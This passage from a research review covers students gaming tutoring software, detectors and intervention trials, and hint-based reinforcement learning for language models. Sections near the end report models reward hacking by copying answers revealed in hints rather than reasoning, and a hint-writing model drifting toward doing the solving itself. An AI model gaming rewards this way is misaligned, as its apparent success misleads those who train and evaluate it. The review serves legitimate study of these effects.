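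The observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons. In both, the features most closely linked to gaming involved errors and repeated quick actions, but they included errors on pop-up menus and fast entries where the answer was a number in the scatterplot lesson, and strings of brief help requests in the geometry lesson. The six best features from the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of only 0.06 with gaming in the geometry lesson. The students' intention may have been the same, but the detector had learned the particular clicks that each interface allowed.

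The 2008 detector from Baker and colleagues worked on new lessons, so machine-learned detectors don't always transfer poorly. The 2005 results are still a good reason to test a detector on each new lesson before relying on it there.

### Rules taken from an expert

A person who recognises gaming in one lesson can usually recognise it in another, so Paquette's team tried to copy how an expert judges it. They labelled clips alongside an experienced coder, had her think aloud as she worked, and interviewed her. From this they identified 19 signs she relied on, such as pausing too briefly to think or entering the same answer in a different box. They combined these signs into 13 patterns of two to four actions, and a clip that matches any pattern counts as gaming.

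The coder had labelled 10,397 clips from an algebra tutor and marked 6.8 percent as gaming. On a held-out quarter of the data, the patterns reached a kappa of 0.33 with her labels, compared with 0.24 for an earlier machine-learned detector for the same tutor. Neither figure is high. A detector with a kappa of 0.33 that flagged as many clips as the expert did would agree with her on only about 38 percent of its flags.

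The rules transfer better to other lessons. In their 2015 study, Paquette and colleagues applied them unchanged to the scatterplot lesson, which two other experts had labelled. Kappa rose to between 0.46 and 0.48. It was slightly higher on clips where the two experts agreed, which suggests that doubtful labels account for some of the errors.

On ASSISTments the kappa was only 0.23 to 0.26. Students there first give just the final answer to a problem, and the program breaks the problem into steps only after an error or a request for help. Nearly three-quarters of the clips had fewer than three actions, so a pattern had little chance to appear. The imported rules still did better than a detector other researchers built for ASSISTments in 2006, which reached 0.18 on new data, but worse than one from 2013, which reached 0.37.

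Paquette and colleagues also had an algorithm combine the expert's signs into new patterns. This raised the kappa on the algebra tutor from 0.33 to 0.48. On the scatterplot lesson, however, the new patterns scored 0.44 to 0.45, slightly below the expert's rules, which generally did better on ASSISTments too. Much of the algorithm's gain seems to have been specific to the algebra tutor.

### Separating the student from the task

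The expert rules worked poorly in another algebra tutor, and kappa might not have revealed the problem. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022) applied the rules to the logs of 129 students. The rules flagged 18 percent of actions, compared with 3.5 and 6.8 percent in earlier studies of other tutors. The share of a student's actions that were flagged had almost no correlation with how much the student learned (−0.02). In the original version of the tutor, students with more flagged actions learned slightly more, though this could easily be chance.

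The main cause was drop-down menus. Students try menu options quickly, which looks like gaming. In the original version, the menus came in later units, which the stronger students reached sooner, so those students collected more flags.

In a 2022 paper and a longer 2023 version, Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. A coder who reads a clip doesn't know how other students behave on the same step, or whether this student gets similar steps right later on, so two coders can agree perfectly and still make the same mistake.

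Their solution borrows from item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A student who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than one who answers the same number of easy questions. Researchers had applied the idea to effort before. *Using response times to model student disengagement* estimated whether a student was trying from the difficulty of the question, the time taken and whether the answer was right. The 2022 model takes the flags from the expert rules as its starting point:

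log odds of a flag = θ + effect of the task format + effects of pre-test score and practice

Here θ is the student's own tendency. The effects of pre-test score and practice can differ between formats. The model outputs *e* to the power of θ, which is 1 for an average student.

The published coefficients imply that the rules would flag about 11 percent of an average student's actions in text boxes, 27 percent in menus and 3 percent in tables. The same raw percentage can therefore reflect different tendencies. Suppose two otherwise average students each have 27 percent of their actions flagged, one in menus and the other in text boxes. The first has a tendency of 1, which is normal for menus, while the second has a tendency of about 3, or three times the usual odds for text boxes.

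The researchers judged the model by how strongly the estimated tendency correlates with learning gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved between the two tests. They did not check it against fresh human labels, so its results can't be compared with the kappas above. The correlation strengthened from −0.02 to −0.18 in the 2019 data, from −0.04 to −0.20 in 2020, and from −0.29 to −0.36 in 2021. The team chose the model's terms partly by which ones strengthened this correlation in 2019, so the later years are the fairer test.

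The adjustment can change a study's conclusions. In 2020, the raw flags suggested that a redesigned tutor had cut gaming by 9 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after the adjustment. The drop came mostly from the removal of menu tasks, which made up 31 percent of actions in the original tutor and 6 percent in the redesigned one, rather than from a change in students' behaviour.

The estimates are also more consistent than the raw flags, but not consistent enough to conclude much about one student. When Huang and colleagues split each student's task formats into two random halves, the share of flagged actions in one half had no reliable positive correlation with the share in the other (−0.20, 0.06 and 0.11 in the three years). For the estimated tendencies, the correlations were 0.24, 0.25 and 0.32.

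A serious objection to treating common behaviour as innocent is that it can hide gaming by a whole class. If a confusing menu drives every student to guess, the model treats the guessing as an effect of the menu and assigns no student an unusual tendency to game. The researchers argue that much of this behaviour is a normal way to learn from such tasks, and some of it may be. But Baker's finding that lessons can explain most of the variation in gaming suggests that a bad task can also provoke real gaming. Designers looking for such tasks would learn more from the format effects than from the students' scores. The tendency also describes a student over weeks of work, so the software can't use it alone to decide when to step in.

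### Old detectors on newer data

Labelling takes a lot of work, so developers may keep using a detector for years without checking it. Levin and colleagues call the loss of accuracy over that time "detector rot". They trained four types of detector on 18,737 labelled clips from 2005 and tested them on 594 clips from 2021.

The software changed a good deal between 2005 and 2021, so the same behaviour could produce different log data. In 2005, students could click through hints as fast as they liked, but in 2021 they had to wait a few seconds for each new one. The earlier tutor counted any hint request on a first attempt as an error, while the later one counted only a request for the bottom-out hint. Developers had also changed which mistakes the tutor recognised as common misconceptions.

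| Detector type | AUC, trained and tested on 2005 data | AUC, trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | AUC, trained and tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

The decision tree, the simplest method, still worked after 16 years. The random forest was the best detector on the 2005 data but did no better than chance on the 2021 data. Testing on unseen students did not reveal this problem because they used the same software as the students in the training data.

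XGBoost's AUC of 0.333 is worse than chance, because it rated the honest clip as more suspicious in two-thirds of pairs. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUC of 0.667, so the features still carried information, but some of them now indicated the opposite of what they had before. This fits the researchers' suspicion about error types. The 2005 version of XGBoost relied heavily on whether a mistake was a recognised misconception, which may indicate an honest attempt, or an unrecognised one, which may indicate a guess. If developers move mistakes from one category to the other, the categories no longer indicate the same behaviour. The decision tree used a wider range of features, including whether the student was on a first attempt and how well they knew the skill. The researchers couldn't establish which change in the software or the students caused the decline.

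The 2021 data contain only 31 gaming clips, so the results are imprecise. The decision tree's rough 95 percent interval is 0.61 to 0.82, so it may have lost more accuracy than the table shows. XGBoost's failure is clearer because its interval is entirely below 0.5.

A random forest trained on the new clips was a better choice in 2021 than the old tree. It reached 0.929, compared with 0.716 for the tree, and needed only about 600 new labels. Relabelling a small sample after each major redesign therefore looks like a better policy than relying on a simple method to last. A developer would need that sample anyway to know whether the old detector had failed.

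### What gamed data does to estimates of knowledge

Gaming can also make the tutor underestimate what a student knows. Suppose a student has an estimate of 0.90 for a skill and asks for a hint just to save typing. The 2005 tutor counts the request as an error, and with the settings from the earlier worked example of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the estimate falls to about 0.58. The student must then get two first attempts right to pass the mastery threshold of 0.95, so the program assigns practice they don't need.

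Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in real scores. They had used ASSISTments to predict 68 students' scores on a Massachusetts state mathematics test marked out of 54. The predictions correlated well with the actual scores (0.7) but were 9 points too low on average, and the team suspected that gaming was partly responsible. None of their measures of gaming significantly explained the shortfall, and about half were related to it in the opposite direction from what the team expected. The students had used the program for only about 40 minutes each, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

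Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with simulated gaming in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, released in December 2025. They added the gaming to two sets of student records at rates of 5, 25 and 50 percent, then trained three kinds of model on the altered records: Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a regression model that counts practice attempts, and a neural network. They measured how well each model predicted whether other students, whose records were unaltered, would answer correctly.

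Random errors lowered the AUC the most, by 15.2 percent on average, enough to take a model from 0.75 to about 0.64. In the worst case, with the regression model and a rate of 50 percent, the AUC fell by 28 percent. Simulated hint abuse lowered it by 1.8 percent on average, and systematic guessing made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can tolerate systematic guessing, for instance because Bayesian Knowledge Tracing already allows for lucky guesses and slips.

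The large figure for random errors is a poor guide to ordinary classrooms. To simulate careless guessing, the researchers turned correct answers into wrong ones, which erased evidence of knowledge that students had shown. Real guessers often lack the knowledge, and when they do, their wrong answers are accurate evidence. A rate of 50 percent is also about ten times the share of gaming clips in the data that Levin and colleagues used. At 5 percent, the damage was a third to a half as large.

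The hint-abuse result comes from one of the two sets of records. The researchers excluded the other because, they write, its tutor had no hint button. But the excluded records appear to come from the same 59 algebra students whose logs Paquette and colleagues used, and Paquette's team describes a tutor that gives hints on request.

Liu and colleagues also measured predictions for other students, and they leave the effect on the gaming student's own mastery estimate to future work. That effect matters for detection too, because some detectors use the mastery estimate as a feature. If Ben had clicked through a hint the day before to save typing, his estimate might be 0.58 instead of 0.90, and a classifier would be less likely to classify his quick corrections as honest work.

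## Intervention trials: what happens when software responds to gaming

The obvious response to gaming is to block the tricks students use, for example by making them wait for the next hint. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that students could then find new tricks, which designers would block in turn, and that each block could make the tutor slower or less helpful for students who used it honestly.

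Researchers have since tried several responses to gaming, including blocking the tricks students use. Their trials also test whether gaming is a cause of poor learning or only a symptom. If it is a cause, reducing gaming should improve learning.

### Delaying help or turning the lesson into a game

In 2005, Murray and VanLehn tried a mild restriction, advising students to ask for hints only when they really needed them and delaying the hints by ten seconds. Students used fewer hints and performed about as well overall, according to a review in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024). Students with little prior knowledge seemed to do better, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant.

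Vanacore and colleagues studied a much stronger restriction, using data from 1,976 seventh-grade students at ten schools in the south-eastern United States. Students were randomly assigned to one of four algebra programs, which they used for nine half-hour sessions. Two groups worked on the same problems in ASSISTments. One group could ask for hints at any time, learned immediately whether each answer was right, and could try again until it was. The other could submit only one answer per problem and got hints and corrections after finishing the whole problem set, which made hint abuse and systematic guessing impossible.

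The other two groups played games. In DragonBox, students free a dragon by isolating its box on one side of the screen, which amounts to solving an equation for x. In From Here to There!, they drag numbers and symbols to turn one expression into another in as few steps as possible.

The researchers wanted to know whether students who tend to game would do better in the other three programs. But they could observe gaming only in the group with instant help. Students in the delayed group had no chance to game, so the researchers couldn't tell which of them would have gamed.

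The researchers solved this by treating the tendency to game as something students had before the trial, like their knowledge of algebra. In the group with instant help, they flagged gaming using the expert rules from Paquette's team, then fitted a formula to predict the flags from earlier test scores, questionnaires about mathematics, and the student's teacher and school. They applied the formula to the other groups to estimate how much each student would have gamed with instant help.

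Suppose a student in the delayed group had a low state test score and rushed through the pre-test. Similar students with instant help were often flagged, so the model gives this student a high estimated tendency to game and compares the student's post-test score with theirs. Because these estimates are imperfect, the model adds random variation to them and repeats the calculation thousands of times, so that the final results reflect the uncertainty about who would have gamed.

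The table gives the effects implied by the published coefficients, relative to instant help, in standard deviations of the post-test. In the table, a student with a high tendency has about 2.7 times the average student's odds of being flagged in a given clip, and a student with a low tendency has about 0.37 times those odds.

| Tendency to game | Delayed help | From Here to There! | DragonBox |
|---|---|---|---|
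| Low | −0.20 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Average | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| High | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Delaying help made gaming impossible but probably reduced learning for the average student. The estimated loss fell to zero only for students with a high tendency to game, and about 5 percent of students had an even higher tendency. In the model, the probability that delay suits gamers better than other students was about 90 percent, so that finding is uncertain too.

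With instant help, each one-point rise in the tendency to game was associated with a post-test score about half a standard deviation lower. Delaying help reduced that gap by only about a fifth. This suggests that much of the gap comes from something other than gaming during the sessions, although the delay also took away useful feedback, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The estimates also depend on a detector whose labels matched those of human coders poorly on ASSISTments, and many students dropped out of the original trial, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

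DragonBox probably helped students whatever their tendency to game the system, while From Here to There! probably did more for students who rarely do. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that the goals in From Here to There! were too abstract for students who tend to game the system. That would fit Baker's finding that students do this more in abstract lessons, but the researchers didn't measure it in either program.

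A 2021 study by Richey and colleagues, which Vanacore and colleagues review, found that students gamed the system less in a game version of a mathematics tutor than in the ordinary version, and learned more. In the statistical analysis, the reduction in gaming accounted for the whole learning advantage. This is some of the better evidence that gaming causes poor learning, but it isn't conclusive, because the game may have made students more interested in the mathematics, which could have separately reduced gaming and improved learning.

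### Disapproval and extra exercises

Baker and colleagues tried a more targeted response in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006). They added an animated dog to a Cognitive Tutor and connected it to their gaming detector. The dog looked pleased when students worked properly and displeased when they gamed. If a student got through a step by gaming, the tutor gave extra exercises on the material the student had skipped.

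Observers saw 33 percent of the 51 students with the ordinary tutor gaming at least once, compared with 18 percent of the 51 students with the dog. The difference was large but only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the students with the dog who still gamed did so about as often as gamers in the other group. The two groups showed no overall difference in learning. Vanacore and colleagues say the trial significantly reduced gaming and improved learning, which overstates both results.

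Students who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than students who game usually do. This is promising because the exercises gave them practice on the steps they had avoided. But students received the exercises because of their behaviour, not at random, so the comparison can't show that the exercises caused the improvement. Students who start with low scores also have more room to improve.

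Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) and Xia and colleagues (2020) showed students graphs of their own behaviour. Gaming fell in both studies, but neither team measured the effect on learning. The graphs may have made students reflect on how they were working, or just reminded them that the software was recording them. In the second case, students might learn to produce a good-looking graph, which would be another way of gaming the system.

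### Teaching students how to use help

The Help Tutor is designed to teach students better habits in using help. It works alongside a geometry tutor and comments when a student uses help badly, for example by asking for the next hint without taking time to read the last one. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) tested it in two studies, reported in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*.

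In the first study, with 58 students, the feedback improved how students used the tutor's help. The second study, with 67 students, added practice in judging one's own knowledge and classroom lessons on using help. Students' use of help improved similarly, and the improvement lasted through the following month, when the feedback was off. This makes it unlikely that students were only avoiding the messages.

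These better habits did not clearly help students learn geometry, though. In the team's classroom evaluation of the larger package, students knew more about how to use help well, but they learned no more geometry and did not use help any better when working on paper.

### Offering hints before students ask

In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020) gave students more help instead of less. In their logic tutor, Deep Thought, students derive a conclusion from given statements one step at a time. Before each step, a classifier trained on earlier students' work predicts whether the student is likely to be unproductive, either by spending a long time on a step that doesn't lead towards a short proof or by making several such steps quickly in a row.

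If the classifier predicts that the student will have trouble, the tutor displays a statement worth deriving next. The student still has to work out which rule and which earlier statements produce it, so the hint can't be copied as an answer.

The trial used a homework assignment in a university mathematics course. The researchers randomly assigned 70 students to the version with predicted hints and 53 to a version that gave hints only on request. In the first group, 66 students finished the assignment, and in the second, 45 did.

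Students in the group with predicted hints asked for a hint within 17 seconds of starting a step about 6 times each, compared with 15 times in the other group. Maniktala and colleagues interpret this as less gaming, but part of the difference is probably because students who have just received a hint have less reason to request one. The researchers also checked for students making bad steps on purpose to get more hints, and found no sign of it.

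The results on learning are more convincing. On a final test without hints, students in the predicted-hints group took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 minutes for the comparison group, and the two groups had similar mistake rates. The predicted-hints group also wrote shorter proofs, but that result is less certain than reported. The p-value of 0.04 matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. A larger share of the comparison group dropped out, so if those who left were the weaker students, the true benefit could be larger than the trial found.

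The students who did better on this test had received more hints in training, an average of 34 compared with 14, so more help doesn't necessarily make students dependent on it. Timing may matter, because in earlier terms, when the tutor offered hints at random moments, students who received more of them took longer on the final test. But the researchers never directly compared predicted hints with the same number of random ones.

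### A chatbot that withholds the answer

A trial at a Turkish high school compared performance with and without help more directly. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students who practised mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

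The trial had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on a set of problems and took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Practice scores counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to get correct answers in any way they could.

Researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first practised with only their textbooks and notes. The second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a chatbot instructed to ask what the student had tried, give small hints and never reveal the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

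| Group | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that withholds answers | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Scores are out of 100, and the chatbot groups' scores are adjusted for differences such as earlier grades. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the loss of about 1 to 10 points. The chatbot that withheld answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores almost unchanged. The upper end of its interval is an exam gain of about 2 points, so the restriction seems to have prevented the harm without adding any learning.

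Many students were probably copying the ordinary chatbot's answers without checking them, which may explain why it did harm. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", which is much like clicking straight through to a bottom-out hint. When the researchers asked the chatbot this question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students' practice scores were lower on problems the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its arithmetic slips, which students should have been able to catch, affected scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did.

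Bastani and colleagues argue that copying, rather than the chatbot's mistakes, caused the lower exam scores. The chatbot's faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no significant effect on students' scores on the matching exam problem. But the estimates are imprecise and, taken at face value, imply that the chatbot's errors caused about a third of the drop in exam scores. The chatbot that withheld answers was also given better information than the ordinary one, so the trial can't fully separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of accurate help.

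The students didn't notice how the chatbots affected their learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the restricted chatbot thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. The unaided exam revealed a problem that neither their opinions nor their practice scores showed.

Chatbots don't always reduce learning. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) reports a randomised trial that replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in four high-school classes. Students learned at least as much as before, and one group learned significantly more. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) found no overall effect of chatbot access in two experiments, but the effect depended on how students used it. Students who had the chatbot produce solutions covered more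 topics but understood each one less, while students who asked for explanations understood more.

In the Turkish trial, students lost all help at once when the exam began. Developers sometimes remove hints gradually when they train language models, but none of these trials tested that approach with students.

### Testing the arms-race warning

The trials provide little direct evidence of an arms race, but most were too short to reveal one, since students need time to discover a new trick and share it with classmates. In the Turkish trial, students with the restricted chatbot asked for help and attempted answers more often as the sessions went on, the opposite of what the warning predicts. But they had only four sessions, and a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to stop them from using other websites.

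Students working alone can easily get around a tutor's restrictions by opening another program, so a tutor can withhold every answer and still fail to stop them from copying one. According to FutureEd, an education research organisation, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found signs that students were using outside AI to answer problems in the mathematics program ALEKS. The signs disappeared when students worked under supervision. This doesn't show that restrictions drove students to outside AI, since they might have used it anyway.

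Blocking one trick doesn't end gaming within the software. Levin and colleagues still found gaming in MATHia's 2021 logs, although by then students had to wait between hints.

The warning about honest students has more support, at least for strong restrictions. Delaying all help until the end of a problem set probably made the average student learn less, while the ten-second delay did no measurable harm. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding instant help only when a student is gaming, so that everyone else can keep using it. They haven't tested this, and a detector's false alarms would take help away from students who were using it properly.

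## Training experiments with hints: skill or dependence

In 2022 Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman published STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own reasoning. The model attempts each problem, and the researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. When the model fails, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then train the model on this reasoning with the answer removed from the question, as though it had solved the problem alone.

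The answer works like a bottom-out hint, and a good student might also write a justification after reading one. Shih and colleagues found that students who seem to think longer about a bottom-out hint tend to learn more. But STaR checks only whether the reasoning ends in the right answer, which the model has already seen. A model told that x = 4 solves 3(2x − 5) = 9 could write 6x − 5 = 9, conclude that x = 4, and pass the check. Training would then reinforce the mistake of not multiplying the 5 by 3.

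Newer methods give a model hints during reinforcement learning and test it without them. The results suggest that hints can build skill, but that the benefit shrinks or disappears when hints reveal too much or are given too often.

### Problems that teach nothing

Developers add hints to rescue problems on which every rollout would otherwise fail. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how often a problem is useful. If the model has probability *p* of solving a problem and makes *G* attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers to compare is

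1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a 1 percent chance of success on each, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is about 8 percent, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. A hint that raises the success rate to 20 percent makes the problem useful 83 percent of the time. The best success rate is 50 percent. If a hint raises the success rate to 99 percent, the problem is again useful only about 8 percent of the time, because almost every attempt is right. Developers therefore have a reason to keep hints modest even if they care only about giving the model something to learn from.

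Liao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems. In ordinary training, the model never got a correct answer to 40 percent of them, so those problems were wasted. With hints, that share fell to 30 percent. For Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with much more prior training in mathematics, the share was about 1 percent with or without hints.

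### How much a hint gives away

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method in which models write their own hints. Before training, the model sees each problem with its answer and explains why the answer is right, much as in STaR. It then turns the explanation into a general hint that leaves out the calculations and the answer. During training, the model first tries each problem without the hint. If every attempt fails, it makes a new group of attempts, all but one with the hint.

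The researchers compared four kinds of hint, from the vaguest to the most explicit. One of their problems is to find what percentage of the balls handed out at a school football match are yellow. The vaguest hint is to count the yellow balls, count all the balls and divide. The second gives the first quarter of a worked solution, including the number of yellow balls, 288. The third is a full explanation that ends in the answer, 14.35 percent. The last gives only the answer, with an instruction to the model not to accept it blindly.

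The more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model did without hints. Models that saw the answer often learned to repeat it without reasoning, despite the instruction, and did badly on tests without it. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it closely resembles a student copying a bottom-out hint.

Training with hints can favour copying over independent work. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Seven rollouts copy the answer from a hint, and an eighth attempts the problem without the hint and fails. The average reward is 0.875. If the training algorithm subtracts this average, each copied answer gets +0.125 and the failed attempt gets −0.875. If all eight had copied, each reward minus the average would have been zero, and these rewards would not have changed the model.

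Training with vague hints raised the models' unaided scores slightly. On six tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 37.5 percent after training with its own hints and 35.9 percent after training without hints. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 80.1 and 79.3 percent. Hints from o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, raised Llama's score further, to 39.3 percent, so the quality of a vague hint also matters.

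How often the model got hints mattered more than these averages show. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama with a hint on every problem, it scored 53.1 percent unaided on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 58.0 percent when trained with hints only after a complete failure, and 56.9 percent when trained without hints.

The model trained with unnecessary hints scored almost four points below the one trained without hints, which suggests that the hints did some harm. Missed learning alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Hints on easy problems make every rollout correct, which leaves nothing to learn from, but the researchers introduced these hints only after ordinary training had stopped improving the model, so its score should have stayed about the same. The gap is the best sign of dependence in the study, although it comes from one small model.

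Chen and colleagues also argue that hints let a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave Llama 1,024 attempts at each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The share solved rose from 63.6 to 69.7 percent with self-written hints, and to 95.2 percent with hints from o4-mini. These gains are weak evidence of new knowledge, because GPQA is multiple choice. A model that varied its guesses would eventually choose the right option on nearly every question, just as a student can find the right answer in tutoring software by clicking each option in turn.

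Liao and colleagues found less harm from detailed hints. Their method, SAGE, also has the model write hints from a reference solution, at three levels of detail. In one problem, the model must find the bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The least detailed hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of the base, *b*. The most detailed hint gives the expressions, *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and shows how to eliminate *b* by subtracting a multiple of the first from the second, but the model still has to finish the calculation.

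The researchers tested the levels on 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in ordinary training. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 53.3 before this training and 54.1 after training without hints. With hints it wrote itself, it scored 56.7, 56.4 and 57.1 at the three levels, from least to most detailed. The differences between levels are too small to mean much, so detail alone did no visible harm. The two studies are compatible if hints do harm mainly by revealing the answer, which none of the SAGE hints do.

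SAGE also provides some evidence against growing dependence. The model first tries each problem without a hint and gets one only if every rollout fails. Llama needed hints on fewer problems as training went on, so it was solving more of them unaided.

STaR's practice of removing the hint before training on the reasoning did not work well in a version of SAGE. Liao and colleagues let the model generate its reasoning with the hint, then trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. It scored 56.5, compared with 59.2 when the hint stayed in during training. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the input used to generate the text and the input used in training. Keeping the hint avoids the mismatch, but the model then practises solving problems with a hint, and some of that practice has to carry over to solving them without one.

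### Hint reliance and what it guarantees

In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of how well a success with a hint should carry over to attempts without one. They contrast two hints for a student who has to simplify an expression. The first suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the student might have thought of alone. The second gives the key step, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). A model's solution probably depends more on the second hint than on the first.

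Hint reliance puts a number on this dependence. For a single rollout it is

log P(rollout with the hint) − log P(rollout without the hint).

P is the probability that the model writes exactly that text, and the logarithm is natural. To find the two probabilities, the researchers run a finished rollout through the model twice, once with the hint in the input and once without it. They get ρ by averaging the result over the correct rollouts that the model produced with the hint.

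A low ρ guarantees a minimum rate of unaided success. Let *p_h* be the success rate with the hint and *p* the rate without it. The probability of one particular correct rollout with the hint equals *p_h* times that rollout's share of all correct rollouts with the hint. The same holds without the hint, using *p* and the rollout's share of correct unaided rollouts. The rollout's reliance is therefore

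log(*p_h* / *p*) + log(share with the hint / share without the hint).

When we average this over the correct hinted rollouts, the second term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the model finds the same solutions in the same proportions with and without the hint, and positive otherwise. Since it can't be negative, ρ is at least log(*p_h* / *p*), which rearranges to

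*p* ≥ *p_h* · exp(−ρ).

Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time with a hint. If ρ is 0.5, it must solve the problem at least 36 percent of the time without the hint (0.6 × 0.61). If ρ is 3, that minimum falls to 3 percent (0.6 × 0.05).

The second figure doesn't prove that the model depends on the hint. For example, a model might solve a quadratic equation 60 percent of the time with or without a hint. Unaided, it uses the quadratic formula in 95 percent of its correct solutions and factors in the other 5 percent. A hint to factor makes it factor every time. Each factoring solution is now 20 times as probable as before, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The guaranteed unaided success rate is then only 3 percent, although the true rate is still 60 percent.

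Even the wording of a solution can raise measured reliance on a hint. Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" had this effect, because the model began its responses with words like "Given the hint". A model would rarely write that without a hint, even if the rest of its reasoning were the same.

Some reliance is also unavoidable when a hint works. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time unaided and 50 percent with a hint, ρ must be at least the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. The guarantee describes the model when it is measured, before it has learned from the hinted rollouts. Reliance is therefore better for comparing two hints on the same problem than for judging whether a trained model has become dependent.

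Xia and colleagues use it for this comparison. In their method, HiLL, a second model writes four hints for each problem the first model failed. The hint writer sees the reference solution and one failed attempt, and it gets a penalty if a hint leaks the answer. Otherwise, its reward is high when a hint produces a mix of right and wrong rollouts, and lower when the right ones rely heavily on the hint.

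For this reward, the researchers divide each rollout's total reliance by its length so that long rollouts don't dominate. For example, a total of 3 over 600 word fragments becomes 0.005. The formula above uses only the total, so the much smaller values the researchers plot do not guarantee any particular success rate.

Without the penalty for reliance, the hint writer did more and more of the solving itself. Reliance rose steadily during training, and the hints were longer and contained more mathematics. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, it wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and the first model then succeeded 38 percent of the time. With the penalty, it wrote an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and eliminating it, and the success rate was 13 percent. In tutoring terms, the drift towards giving answers came from the tutor,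 which was rewarded when the student solved the problem.

The penalty improved unaided performance. Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, averaged 44.2 percent on six mathematics tests with the penalty and 42.7 percent without it. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 24.6 percent with it and 23.7 percent without it. Even without the penalty, both models did better than after training with no hints, when Qwen averaged 41.1 percent and Llama 21.9 percent. Higher reliance on hints seems to have reduced their benefit without making them harmful.

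These comparisons somewhat favor the hints. The researchers matched the number of training steps, but each step with HiLL took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a step of ordinary training. A model trained without hints for the same amount of computer time might have narrowed the gap.

### Taking the hints away

A human tutor normally helps less as the student improves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, tried this with Nemotron-1.5B, a small Nvidia model. They selected problems that the model rarely solved and gave it the first half of a worked solution to each. After 100 training steps they cut this to the first quarter and continued for another 1,900 steps.

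The model trained with hints averaged 63.26 percent on five sets of competition problems when tested without hints. A model trained on the same problems for the same number of steps without hints averaged 60.44, and the starting model averaged 53.14. The hinted model did better on all five sets, and it reached 61.05 after only 1,100 steps. This is good evidence that training with partial solutions can help a model more quickly learn skills that remain when the hints are gone.

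The benefit depended on reducing the hints. A model that saw half the solution for all 2,000 steps averaged 60.26, about the same as a model trained with no hints.

Li and colleagues tried a final stage with no hints and saw no further gain, probably because hints showing a quarter of the solution already gave so little help. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 problems without a hint, on 3,155 with a quarter of the solution, and on only 143 with half. The successful run therefore began with a short period of heavy help, and most of it was close to unaided practice.

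Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, gradually removed all the hints. Their method, PieceHint, uses a stronger model to divide a solution into steps and rate the importance of each. A hard problem starts with the three most important steps as hints. PieceHint removes the least important remaining hint after every two times the problem appears in training, so after six appearances the model has to work alone.

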